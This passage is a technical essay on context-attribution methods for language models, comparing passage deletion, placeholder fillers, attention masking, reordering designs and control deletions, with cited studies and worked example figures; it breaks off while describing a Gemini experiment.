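A marker such as "[removed]" seems more honest than a gap that nobody can see, but it gives the model extra information. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, then asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The scores below combine how many missing lines a model found with how many of its answers were right, on a scale from 0 to 100:

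| Model | Unmarked gaps | Gaps marked "missing line" | Gaps marked with ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that a model cannot attend to text that is absent but can attend to a marker, which is a token like any other. They did not test this explanation by examining the models' internals. In a deletion test, the model doesn't have the original for comparison, so it should notice unmarked gaps even less often. The models they tested are from early 2025, and newer ones may well detect more of the gaps.

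For attribution, this is a reason to prefer plain deletion to a visible marker. A model given sources containing "[removed]" may decline to answer or become less certain because the marker indicates that something is missing. That lowers the probability of the original answer for a reason unrelated to the passage's content. The underscores show that a marker without words can also have this kind of effect.

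### Irrelevant text can help or harm

Even ordinary sentences with no bearing on the question change the answer. Kukreja and colleagues put different sentences in front of "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how the raw score for "Berlin" changed. "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raised it by 4.8 compared with the question alone. Their figures make it possible to calculate how far the score would fall if a tester removed that sentence and put another in its place:

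| Replacement | Effect on "Berlin" compared with the question alone | Fall from the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | 3.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 4.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 | 5.0 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 | 5.9 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | 7.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | 7.4 |

The measured importance of the same sentence ranges from 3.0 to 7.4, depending on what replaces it. The replacement about France helps the model by showing what kind of answer to give. The replacement about Munich supports a rival answer, so its figure includes both the loss of true information and the effect of false information.

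These sentences differ somewhat in length, and the prompts contain nothing else, so the choice of filler probably matters much less in a prompt with 20 passages. Kukreja and colleagues also found that the harm stopped growing at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, and a typical set of search results contains far more than that.

On average, a short unrelated statement lowered the right answer's raw score by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in both models, by 1.88 and 0.48 respectively. A filler that seems harmless in one model therefore needs to be tested again in another.

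Larger models of that generation were also affected. Adding one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems reduced the accuracy of the answer's first token from 90% to 84% in Qwen2.5-72B and from 58% to 41% in Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024. The newer models that Luo and colleagues tested lost only a few points when the prompt gained several whole documents, although that was a different task.

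One comparison by Kukreja and colleagues supports the use of matched filler. They measured how much irrelevant text reduced support for the right answer in the attention heads they had linked to the harm. The reduction was much smaller when they compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of exactly the same number of tokens than when they compared it with an empty space. Most of the lost support in those heads therefore seems to come from the presence of extra text, regardless of its content, and a matched placeholder can hold that kind of effect constant.

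### Filler that helps a model calculate

Meaningless tokens can also improve an answer, although Lanham and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 when they replaced a model's written reasoning with dots. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) presents this result as a sign that models need training before they can use such filler.

Results from larger models have since changed the picture. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and had the models answer without written reasoning. Between the question and the answer, they inserted dots, numbers in order or letters of the alphabet:

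| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, adding a number to a fact | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3, system of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2, system of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5, adding two facts | 39% | 48% |

The filler gave the models more positions where they could calculate. In DeepSeek V3, the filler tokens attended to the question, and the answer attended to the filler. The researchers could read intermediate results, such as Mozart's age, from the model's internal state at the filler dots. When they copied the filler's stored states from one question to another, the answer often shifted towards the first question's result.

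On the task of adding a number to a fact, filler made of scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse than the same symbols in order. Filler also didn't help in every case. A Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters gained a little from it on a task about letters but nothing on addition.

Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because its tokens cannot attend to a question that comes later. The question comes last in the running example, so replacing passage 10 with dots should not help the model either. But many prompts put the question before the documents. In those prompts, a placeholder comes between the question and the answer and could make a correct answer more likely, which would make the passage seem less important than it is.

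The original passage may have provided the same extra room for calculation. If so, a suitable filler has the advantage over deletion of preserving that room. Brauer and colleagues tested only meaningless symbols, so it is unclear how much models use the tokens of ordinary documents in this way. The effect is probably smaller in models that write out their reasoning, because they have many other tokens to work with.

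### Using several fillers

Plain deletion doesn't escape these objections, because an empty gap also changes the prompt. A practical reply is to try several fillers and report how much the scores vary. Each score is the fall in the answer's log-probability when that filler takes the passage's place. With invented numbers, the results for two passages might be:

| Passage | Deleted | Repeated sentence | Random nouns | Unrelated passage A | Unrelated passage B | Range across fillers |
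|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.15 |

Passage 10 matters whichever filler the tester uses. For passage 3, even the sign of the score depends on the filler, so its deletion score of 0.10 doesn't justify ranking it above another passage with a score near zero.

The range of scores across the four fillers is not a confidence interval, because all four may share a flaw, such as leaving "He" without the name it refers to. Their scores would then agree closely while all being wrong. The tester should also choose the fillers before seeing the results, to avoid keeping only those that support a preferred conclusion. Scores from a version of the passage with a false fact belong in a separate column, since they also measure how readily the model adopts the false answer.

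Unrelated passages are easiest to interpret as placeholders if the tester draws them at random from the same collection as the originals. The score with the original passage minus the average score with the replacements then estimates the effect of having that passage in the prompt instead of a typical other one. The prompt still looks like ordinary search results, which weakens the objection that it is out of distribution. If the scores from ten random replacements have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2/√10, or about 0.06.

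The choice of filler can reverse the apparent direction of the confounds. Closing the gap appears to contribute 0.15 to passage 10's deletion score when the filler is the repeated sentence, but −0.20 when it is random nouns.

Testing 20 passages with four fillers takes 80 runs of the model on top of the 20 deletions. If that is too many, the tester can reduce the total to 40 by deleting every passage once and using the fillers only where the result matters, such as on the five passages closest to the cut-off for citing a source.

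## Can a passage be hidden while its place is kept?

Attention masking avoids the choice of filler. The passage stays in the prompt, but the software stops other tokens from attending to it, so the rest of the text keeps its position and no new text is added. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), which tests attribution scores by hiding up to 20% of the context's tokens, gives another reason to prefer masking: removing tokens would require retokenizing the text, which can change the tokens at the cut.

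### Inside the attention formula

An attention head turns its scores a(i, j) into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. To hide passage 10, the software replaces a(i, j) with minus infinity for every token j in passage 10. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so these tokens get no weight and drop out of the sum. If the other scores stay the same, every visible token's weight grows by the same factor:

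$$\text{masked weight}(i,j) = \frac{\text{weight}(i,j)}{1 - m_i}$$

Here m_i is the share of token i's attention that went to passage 10 before masking. If 20% of the last prompt token's attention went to passage 10 and 30% to passage 14, masking passage 10 raises passage 14's share to 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%.

*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) derives this rule and notes that it is exact only while the layer's queries, keys and values stay fixed. Once masking changes one layer's output, the next layer computes different scores.

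Masking thus removes the hidden text's contribution to a head's output and increases the contribution of the remaining text, as Kukreja and colleagues point out. Deletion does the same, because the attention weights must still add up to 1 across fewer tokens.

### The same computation as a deletion without renumbering

Hiding a passage from every later token in every layer gives the same result as cutting it out and letting the other tokens keep their old position numbers. Liaw and colleagues argue this layer by layer:

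1. Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on the token itself, so the visible tokens start out identical in both runs.
2. In the first layer, the visible tokens have the same queries, keys, values and position numbers, so their attention scores are the same. Passage 10 has zero weight in one run and is absent from the other, which makes no difference to the sums.
3. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the visible tokens leave the layer with identical vectors.
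4. The same reasoning applies to every further layer, up to the final probabilities.

The software still computes vectors for passage 10, but no visible token reads them. Liu's check on a Llama model agrees with the argument.

Liaw and colleagues also hide text partially, because their algorithm estimates the effect of a removal from how the output responds to small changes. They multiply the exponential of each score by 1 − w, where w runs from 0 (visible) to 1 (hidden). Setting w to 0.5 is the same as lowering the score by 0.69. They call the result at w = 1 the exact leave-one-out value, but it measures deletion with the old position numbers kept, so it can differ from the plain deletion score.

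Every token needs something visible to attend to. If passage 1 opens the prompt and the mask hides it even from itself, its first token has nothing to sum over and the attention formula gives 0/0. A start marker outside the passages prevents this. Liu kept the first tokens of each prompt visible for a different reason, to preserve the attention sink.

### Renumbering on the 20 passages

In the running example, the three versions of the prompt compare as follows:

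| | Full prompt | Passage 10 masked | Passage 10 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the question's first token can read, including itself | 3,001 | 2,851 | 2,851 |
| Distance from there back to the end of passage 9 | 1,651 | 1,651 | 1,501 |
| Distance from there back to the end of passage 14 | 901 | 901 | 901 |
| Distance from the start of passage 11 back to the end of passage 9 | 151 | 151 | 1 |

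The masked and deleted versions have the same visible text and differ only in their position numbers. Leaving out Q again, the deletion score therefore splits into

$$[\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ with 10 masked})] + [\log p(R \mid C \text{ with 10 masked}) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without 10})]$$

The first bracket is the masked score, and the second is the effect of renumbering. With invented probabilities for the original answer, two passages might come out like this:

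| Passage | Full | Masked | Deleted | Masked score | Renumbering | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Passage 10 matters on either measure. The whole of passage 3's positive deletion score comes from renumbering.

The masked score still includes effects other than content. Like deletion, masking removes 150 tokens from those that share the model's attention, so that part of the length effect remains. A small part of the position effect may also remain, because a model can get some information about order from how many tokens are visible. With the mask, the first token of passage 11 has 1,350 visible tokens before it instead of 1,500.

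Masking doesn't repair broken references either. If a tester hides "Charlie lives in New York" from all later tokens, the "He" in the next sentence can attend to "John" but not to "Charlie". That sentence then becomes a false statement about John, just as it does after a deletion.

### Hiding the passage from the answer alone

A tester can also mask passage 10 only while the model produces the answer. By then, the model has already processed passages 11 to 20 and the question with passage 10 visible. Their keys and values may carry some information from passage 10, which the model can still use in its answer.

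Liaw and colleagues' test prompt shows how this could happen. It has 12 short news items, followed by a question about the colour of a ceramic coating. The seventh item reports that the coating turns blue when heated. When the model processes the word "coating" in the question, it can attend to the seventh item and store something about "blue" in that word's vector. Hiding the seventh item from the answer tokens does not remove this stored information.

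The mask must also stop the last token of the prompt from attending to the passage, because the model predicts the first answer token from that position. Otherwise, the model would predict a one-word answer with the whole passage still visible.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) gives an idea of how much information travels through intermediate tokens. In multiple-choice prompts with the context first, then the question and the options, the researchers blocked attention from the option tokens to the context and left all other attention unchanged. Average accuracy across 21 models and four datasets fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5%, even though the end of the prompt could still attend to the context directly.

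That experiment cut the indirect route and left the direct one open. Hiding a passage from the answer does the reverse, so the experiment doesn't show how often the indirect route would be enough by itself. The filler experiments by Brauer and colleagues come closer, since copying the stored states of meaningless dots from one question to another often shifted the answer.

The two kinds of masking answer different questions:

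| Hidden from | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Every later token | How much does the answer depend on the passage's information, by any route? |
| The last prompt token and the answer | How much does the model need to read the passage directly while answering? |

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.80 with everything visible, 0.65 with passage 10 hidden only from the answer, and 0.30 with the passage hidden from all later tokens. The scores are 0.21 and 0.98. The difference of 0.77 measures how much passage 10 still helps through the later tokens that attended to it, when the answer can't attend to it directly. A tester who used only the narrower mask would conclude that the passage hardly mattered.

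The narrower mask does suit some purposes. Software that stores keys and values often discards some to save memory, which is the subject of *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, and an engineer may want to know whether it can discard passage 10 once the model has processed the prompt. This mask also tends to keep references intact, because the model processes "He" with "Charlie" still visible, before the mask applies. It requires less computation too, since the software can reuse the stored results for the prompt and recompute only the prompt's last token and the answer. The broader mask requires recomputing everything after passage 10.

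### How AT2 hides text

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues removed passages outright in *ContextCite*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues switched to masking in the follow-up method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention, April 2025). They trained AT2 on 2,000 examples per dataset, with 32 random ablations per example. In each ablation, every token of the source text had a one-half chance of being hidden. The paper describes the mask as ignoring the hidden tokens "across layers and heads" and mentions no exception for the tokens between the hidden text and the response, so it appears to be the broader mask. That mask is equivalent to deleting the hidden tokens while the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers.

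An appendix describes the step differently, as setting the attention scores of hidden tokens to zero. "Scores" here probably means the attention weights, after the softmax. Setting a token's score to zero before the softmax would not hide it, because the exponential of zero is 1 and the token would stay in the sum.

When the passages are single tokens and half of them are removed at random, masking preserves distances that deletion would greatly shorten. Two remaining tokens that started ten places apart had nine others between them, of which 4.5 survive on average. Deletion therefore leaves them 5.5 places apart on average, while masking leaves them ten apart. The remaining text makes little sense either way, because half the words are missing.

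The AT2 paper doesn't report how masked scores compare with deletion scores, and no published study appears to have compared the two passage by passage on the same prompts. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applies two measures to the sentences of a model's reasoning. One suppresses attention to a sentence, and the other has the model write the reasoning again, which rewrites the sentence rather than deleting it.

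### What a gap in the position numbers costs

Liu's experiments with secret codes allow a rough comparison because they include the same prompt with neutral filler visible, masked and absent. Adding about 32,000 tokens of random numbers around the evidence lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's log-probability by a median of 0.004 when the numbers were visible and 1.20 when they were masked.

If we treat all the random numbers as one passage, its deletion score is about zero, which is right for text with no bearing on the answer. Its masked score is about 1.20. Masking creates a large error here that plain deletion doesn't, probably because it leaves a long gap in the position numbers.

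Accuracy fell less when the masked span was shorter. Accuracy with masked numbers was 93% at 8,000 tokens, 73% at 24,000 and 52% at 32,000. On MMLU exam questions padded to 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 57.5% with neutral text visible and 53.9% with it masked.

The losses in Liu's two tests, measured against the prompt without filler, come to 0.003 to 0.006 per 150 hidden tokens if they are spread evenly. That is too small to matter for passage 10. But the even spread is only a guess, since a jump of any size in the position numbers may be somewhat unusual for a model. The loss also varies between models. Masking lowered log-probability by only 0.1 to 0.4 in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. All these models are small, and it is not known how well large current models read across holes.

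For short passages, a difference between the masked and plain scores probably reflects the new distances between the remaining tokens. But masking a 20,000-token web page leaves a large gap in the positions, and the masked score may mostly reflect that gap.

### Models that a mask does not fit

A tester needs access to the model's weights and code to apply a mask. Companies that sell access to closed models generally accept text but don't let customers change the attention mask or the position numbers, so testers can't use masking on many of the strongest models.

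Even with open weights, a tester cannot always hide a passage by masking it. Some recent Qwen models use linear attention in many of their layers; Qwen3.6-27B has only 16 layers with full attention. A linear-attention layer has no attention weights to set to zero, so passage 10 would still enter its running summary. For this reason, *Jevidence* removed the tokens instead of masking them when it adapted AT2 to such models. A tester could still delete passage 10 and supply the old position numbers to the full-attention layers. The linear layers would then process the text without passage 10, but its 150 tokens would no longer cause any fading of older material in the running summary.

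In a layer with a sliding window, masking a passage and deleting it are equivalent only if the software measures the window by position numbers. Gemma 4's windows cover 1,024 tokens. If passage 10 lies inside the window and the tester masks it, the current token can read only about 874 others. If the tester deletes it and the software counts the remaining tokens instead, the window extends to cover about 150 older tokens.

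Models that merge keys and values into blocks, such as DeepSeek-V4, can also combine tokens from two passages in one block. With blocks of four tokens, one block would cover tokens 1,349 to 1,352, the last two of passage 9 and the first two of passage 10. Hiding that block removes a little of passage 9, but leaving it visible lets a little of passage 10 through.

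## Can reordering the passages separate position from content?

Attention masking requires access to the model's weights, but anyone who can send a prompt can reorder its passages. The tester can then score the same passage in several positions. Some designs combine reordering with deletion, and others only reorder.

### Averaging over several orders

The most direct design is to repeat the deletion test under several orders and average each passage's scores. Twenty passages have 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to test. Rotation uses only 20 of them. The tester repeatedly moves the first passage to the end until the original order returns, so each passage occupies each position exactly once.

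*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) rotates the answer options of multiple-choice questions, so five options take five runs instead of the 120 needed to test every order. The paper proves that rotation removes position bias exactly if the bias is additive, meaning that each place adds a fixed amount to the probability of whichever option stands there. The proof relies on the options' probabilities adding up to 1, which forces the fixed amounts to add up to zero.

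Nothing forces this for deletion scores. Suppose passage i has a content effect of cᵢ, and place k adds bₖ to the score of any passage there. Its average over n rotations is

$$c_i + \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}{n}$$

The second term may not be zero, but it is the same for every passage. Rotation therefore corrects the ranking, though all the scores may still be too high or too low by the same amount.

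If the bias is not additive, the average can hide large differences between positions. A passage that scores 2.4 in first place and 0 in the other 19 averages 0.12, so it makes sense to report the scores by place as well. The stored answer may also be much less probable under some of the new orders, in which case the average describes how the model uses this set of passages, not why it gave that answer to the original prompt.

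Rotation also leaves most passages in the same order relative to each other. Passage 9 comes before passage 10 in 19 of the 20 rotations. With three passages, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB, so A comes before B in two of them, B before C in two, and C before A in two. Yuan and Yuan (2026) prove in *Rotation Is Not Enough* that an effect that depends on these pairwise orders doesn't cancel across rotations. Checking whether the answers agree across rotations can't detect such an effect.

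They recommend an older statistical design, the Williams square. For four passages, it uses the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each passage still appears in each position once, but the list also includes the reverse of every order, so each passage comes before every other passage in half of the orders. The design needs the same number of orders as rotation when the number of passages is even, and twice as many when it is odd.

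On questions with six answer options, averaging predictions over six rotations of the options left 13.5% of the order-related variation in Qwen3.8-27B and 11.1% in Gemma-4-31B. Averaging over six Williams orders left 5.2% and 6.6%. The Williams orders left less variation than the rotations in all seven models, but the gain in accuracy was small and missed the threshold Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. These percentages may not apply to passages, which are longer than answer options and can refer to each other.

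If only two orders can be tested, a tester can use the original and its reverse. With 20 passages, passage i then appears at positions i and 21 − i, which average 10.5 for every passage. This cancels a position effect that rises or falls steadily through the prompt, but not one that favors both ends, because passage 1 is at an end both times and passage 10 is in the middle both times.

### Crossing presence with place

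A crossed design varies two things independently. Here they are whether the passage is present and where it stands, with a length-matched placeholder for "absent". With invented log-probabilities of the original answer, the results for passage 10 might be:

| | First place | Tenth place | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 10 present | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Placeholder instead | −1.50 | −1.45 | −1.60 |
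| Score | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The average score of 1.22 estimates how much the answer depends on the passage across these places. The differences between the scores show how that dependence varies with place, which is the interaction. Moving passage 10 from tenth to first place raises the log-probability by 0.25. Moving the placeholder the same way lowers it by 0.05, because passages 1 to 9 shift later. Moving passage 10 shifts them too, so the passage itself contributes 0.30 more in first place than in tenth.

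Plain deletion can't make this correction. Deleting passage 10 leaves the same 19-passage prompt wherever the passage stood, so all three positions share one "absent" result.

Whether position and content interact also depends on the scale. Suppose removing the passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.40 in one position and from 0.40 to 0.20 in another. The natural log of the probability falls by 0.69 in both positions, so there is no interaction on that scale. There is an interaction in percentage points, because the probability falls by 40 points in the first position and 20 in the second.

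The placeholder must have the same number of tokens as the passage it replaces, which is easiest with very short passages. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) uses sets of documents that all have the same number of tokens. For a question about the capital of France, one document states the true answer and another is a neutral sentence about snow on the hills. These two documents could serve as the "present" and "absent" versions.

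*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) extends the crossing to every subset of the input in every order. It averages the effect of an item's presence over all positions to get the item's value, then fits a straight line to show how the effect changes with position.

A toy example in the paper shows how deletion scores can miss an item's value when the order is fixed. Someone draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 points, but only if it comes after the bag. The sequence is worth nothing, and removing any one item doesn't change that, so every deletion score is zero. When the order varies, the hats and the bag receive credit.

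For prompts, the straight line can miss a position bias, because it can be flat when a model favours both ends equally. Hill and colleagues tested small classifiers of hospital records and film reviews, not models answering from a prompt. They also had to sample subsets and orders, since 20 passages have about a million subsets and 20! orders.

When two passages contradict each other, a tester may need to cross something other than presence. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a small Gemma 4 model two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". One document carried the label of an older source and the other that of a newer one. Fitch measured the log-probability of "Waterfall" minus that of "Agile" in four versions:

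| Version | First document | Second document | Preference for "Waterfall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older, "Agile" | Newer, "Waterfall" | W + F + S |
| 2 | Newer, "Waterfall" | Older, "Agile" | W + F − S |
| 3 | Older, "Waterfall" | Newer, "Agile" | W − F − S |
| 4 | Newer, "Agile" | Older, "Waterfall" | W − F + S |

Here W is the model's preference for the word itself, F is the effect of the newer label, and S is the effect of being second. Swapping the documents, as in versions 1 and 2, is enough to find S. But the average of those two versions is W + F, so the swap can't separate the label's effect from the model's existing preference for the word. With all four versions, we can find each term separately.

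S ranged from −0.17 to −0.88 across ten prompt wordings, so the model favoured the first document with every wording. Moving a word from second place to first multiplied its odds by 1.4 to 5.9. Fitch used only 13 word pairs, and neither word in a pair was correct. Order probably matters most when, as here, the content gives the model little reason to prefer one word.

### Moving a passage without deleting anything

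A third design keeps every passage and moves only one. The prompt's content and length stay the same, so if the passages make sense in any order, a changed answer must be a position effect. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) uses three versions of the prompt, with the answer document furthest from the question, in the middle of the other documents, or next to the question.

Moving one passage still changes the positions of others. If passage 10 goes to the front, passages 1 to 9 each start 150 tokens later, so the result measures the effect of the whole rearrangement.

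*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive tool that can both delete and reorder retrieved documents. Its "combinations" leave out some documents to test the effect of their presence, and its "permutations" keep them all but change their order. The tool tries the orders most similar to the original first and stops when the answer changes or it reaches a limit.

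They demonstrated it on Llama 2 7B with three sets of documents about tennis:

- Asked for the best of Djokovic, Federer and Nadal, the model named Federer. Every combination that led to this answer included the first document, which ranked players by match wins. But moving that document to second place changed the answer to Djokovic.
- Asked for the latest US Open women's champion, the model correctly took Coco Gauff from the last document. When that document moved towards the middle, it named the previous year's winner, Iga Świątek.
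- Asked how often Djokovic was player of the year from 2010 to 2019, the model said five in every order the tool sampled. Each document covered one year's winner.

In the first case, someone who only tested deletion would attribute the answer to the document's content, although the answer also depended on the document coming first. These are selected examples from one small 2023 model, so they don't show how often such changes occur. In English, the large current models' scores differ by only two or three points between the best and worst positions, which suggests that reordering changes their answers less often. Fitch's results show that a small 2026 model can still be sensitive to order when documents conflict.

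Reordering can also test attribution scores for position bias. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) swapped two context documents and found that the scores partly followed position rather than content. The swap doesn't show whether this bias comes from the model or from the method that computed the scores.

### Deleting from first place

Plain deletion leaves the distances among the other passages and the question unchanged in one case, when the tested passage comes first. Deletion changes distances only across the cut, and here all of this text comes after the cut and moves forward together. With rotary encoding, the renumbering therefore has no effect within this text.

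Deleting the first passage still brings any instructions before it closer to the later text, unless the tester puts them after the passages. It also shortens the prompt, may move the attention sink to the next passage, and may change how a model that merges tokens into blocks groups the later text.

A tester can move any passage to the front before deleting it. For passage 10, this splits the ordinary deletion score into

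$$[\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid \text{10 first})] + [\log p(R \mid \text{10 first}) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without 10})]$$

Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.80 in the original order, 0.84 with passage 10 moved to first place, and 0.30 with passage 10 deleted. The score of 0.98 splits into −0.05 for the move and 1.03 for the deletion from first place. Deleting passage 10 from first place doesn't change the distances between the other 19 passages and the question, or among those passages.

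The 1.03 applies only when passage 10 comes first, which puts it 1,350 tokens further from the question than in the original order. The causal mask also prevents tokens in the first passage from attending to any of the other passages. *Lost in the Prompt Order* describes the same limit for answer options that come before the context they refer to. If passage 4 explains an abbreviation in passage 10, the model now processes the abbreviation without the explanation and can combine the two only at later tokens. The −0.05 includes the effects of these changes, so it isn't simply an error to subtract.

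### The order in a Shapley value

Shapley values do not by themselves account for the order of passages in a prompt. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives the usual explanation, in which the players join a group one by one and each player's share is the average amount they add over all possible orders of joining.

Here, "order" means the order in which passages join the set, not their order in the prompt. When passage B joins before passage A, the method compares a prompt containing only B with one containing both. If A came before B in the original prompt, it usually still does in the prompt containing both.

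Suppose A supports the answer "Lima" and B supports "Quito". The probability of "Lima" is 0.5 with neither passage, 0.9 with A alone and 0.1 with B alone. With both, it is 0.7 if A comes first and 0.3 if B does. The Shapley value of A is then

$$\text{A first in the prompt: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - 0.1) = 0.5$$

$$\text{B first in the prompt: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.1) = 0.3$$

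Each line averages over both orders of joining, but the two values still differ because of the passages' order in the prompt. To remove that difference, the tester must also reorder the passages in the prompt and average again, which gives 0.4.

Several recent methods use Shapley values to share credit among retrieved documents, including *MaxShapley* (2025) and *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025). In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) also varied the order of the prompt, estimating Shapley values under each arrangement for three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ten documents per question.

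Early documents received higher scores when the documents were in the search system's order. That could be position bias, or the search system may have put the most useful documents first. When Randl and colleagues shuffled the documents, the average scores were about equal across positions, which favours the second explanation. In another comparison, they put five retrieved documents either before or after five random ones, and the retrieved documents tended to receive the high scores in both orders.

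But equal averages don't show that each document would keep its score if it moved. The documents were also short, averaging about 50 to 90 words, and Randl and colleagues suggest that this helped the models avoid position bias.

### Comparing places at equal length

A tester who has results from many different prompts but can't rerun them in new orders can still separate position from length by comparing only prompts of similar length. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for search in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*. Their benchmark, PosIR, records where the answer to each query appears in a document. They sort the queries into four groups by document length, each covering a 512-token range, and compare positions only within a group.

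PosIR tests retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and look for the closest match. Retrievers don't write answers, so the results aren't direct evidence about prompts. For each length group, Zeng and colleagues divided each document into 20 equal zones and computed 1 minus the ratio of the worst zone's score to the best zone's. Averaged over ten retrievers, this measure rose from 0.18 for the shortest documents to 0.41 for the longest.

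Some of the rise may come from using a ratio. The retrievers' average score fell from about 69 to 41 out of 100 between those groups, and the same gap in points is a larger share of a lower score. I estimate roughly that an unchanged gap would have raised the measure to only about 0.28, so position does seem to matter more in longer documents. The zones also contain different queries, some of which may be harder than others. A move-only test avoids this problem by comparing a passage with itself.

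The same grouping works for ContextCite's random deletions. In the running example, all runs that keep exactly ten passages have 1,500 tokens of context. A tester can compare the runs where passage 10 comes third with those where it comes eighth, and length can't explain any difference between them. The runs still keep different passages, so the tester needs many runs.

### When the order carries meaning

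All these designs assume that the passages mean the same in any order. Search results from independent websites usually do, apart from labels such as "passage 14", which should move with their text. The assumption fails for several other kinds of prompt:

- In a story, the order is part of the content. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) asks models which of two segments of a novel came first, and shuffling the novel changes the right answer.
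- In a conversation, a reply can end up before its question, or a correction before the request it corrects.
- In code, a line may use a variable before an earlier line has defined it.
- In a ranked list, place indicates quality. The prompts in the Randl study described the documents as ranked by relevance, which was false once they were shuffled.

Chroma's finding that models did better with shuffled filler doesn't show that reordering is safe, because the sentence with the answer in its tests made sense by itself. If only some of the order matters, the tester can move whole documents and keep the sentences within each one in order.

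### What reordering costs

For 20 passages, the number of model runs is:

| Design | Runs |
|---|---|
| Swap each pair of neighbours, delete nothing | 20 |
| Delete each passage once | 21 |
| Move each passage to the front, then delete it | 40 |
| Delete each passage in the original and reversed orders | 42 |
| Cross each passage with a placeholder in three places | About 120 |
| Delete each passage in all 20 rotations | 400 |

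The last figure is below 420 because deleting a passage from the front of one rotation gives the same prompt as deleting it from the end of the next. Runs on reordered prompts can also take more computation than runs with ordinary deletions, because software such as AttriBoT can reuse stored results only up to the first token that differs.

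## Does the measured drop survive comparison with control deletions?

A control deletion shows what removing text does when the text has nothing to do with the answer. The tester deletes a passage of similar length that lacks the answer, scores the stored answer again, and subtracts this drop from the drop for the passage under test. For passage i and control passage j, leaving out Q for brevity, the adjusted score is

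$$[\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } i)] - [\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } j)]$$

$$= \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } j) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } i)$$

The intact prompt cancels, so the adjusted score compares two prompts that each lack one passage.

Let c be a passage's content effect and d the disruption its deletion causes, meaning the position, length and coherence effects and their interactions together. Then

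$$\text{adjusted score} = (c_i + d_i) - (c_j + d_j)$$

The adjusted score equals the content effect of passage i only if the control has no content effect and both deletions disrupt the prompt equally. For example, if the control is a misleading passage with a content effect of −0.5, the adjusted score is 0.5 too high.

### Choosing a control

The best control for position is to delete a neighbouring passage of the same length. In the running example, deleting passage 10 moves passage 11 to tokens 1,351–1,500, while deleting passage 11 leaves passage 10 there. The two shortened prompts have the same length, and passages 1 to 9 and 12 to 20 have the same positions in both. The adjusted score is the effect of having passage 10 in that slot instead of passage 11.

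With a more distant control, some passages are at different positions in the two shortened prompts. If the control is passage 3, passages 4 to 9 start 150 tokens earlier in the prompt without passage 3 than in the other.

Deleting a neighbouring passage as a control doesn't guarantee an equal effect on coherence. If passage 11 opens with "He" and passage 10 supplies the name, deleting passage 10 breaks the reference, but deleting passage 11 doesn't. The control passage may also be needed to answer the question even if it doesn't contain the answer, because it can contain a linking fact, such as which city a laboratory is in.

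### Sixty-four chosen questions

Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, ran this comparison on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their questions came from HybridQA, a dataset of tables whose cells link to Wikipedia passages. The model received five passages per question, and the researchers tested three versions of the prompt:

1. The intact prompt, for 64 questions.
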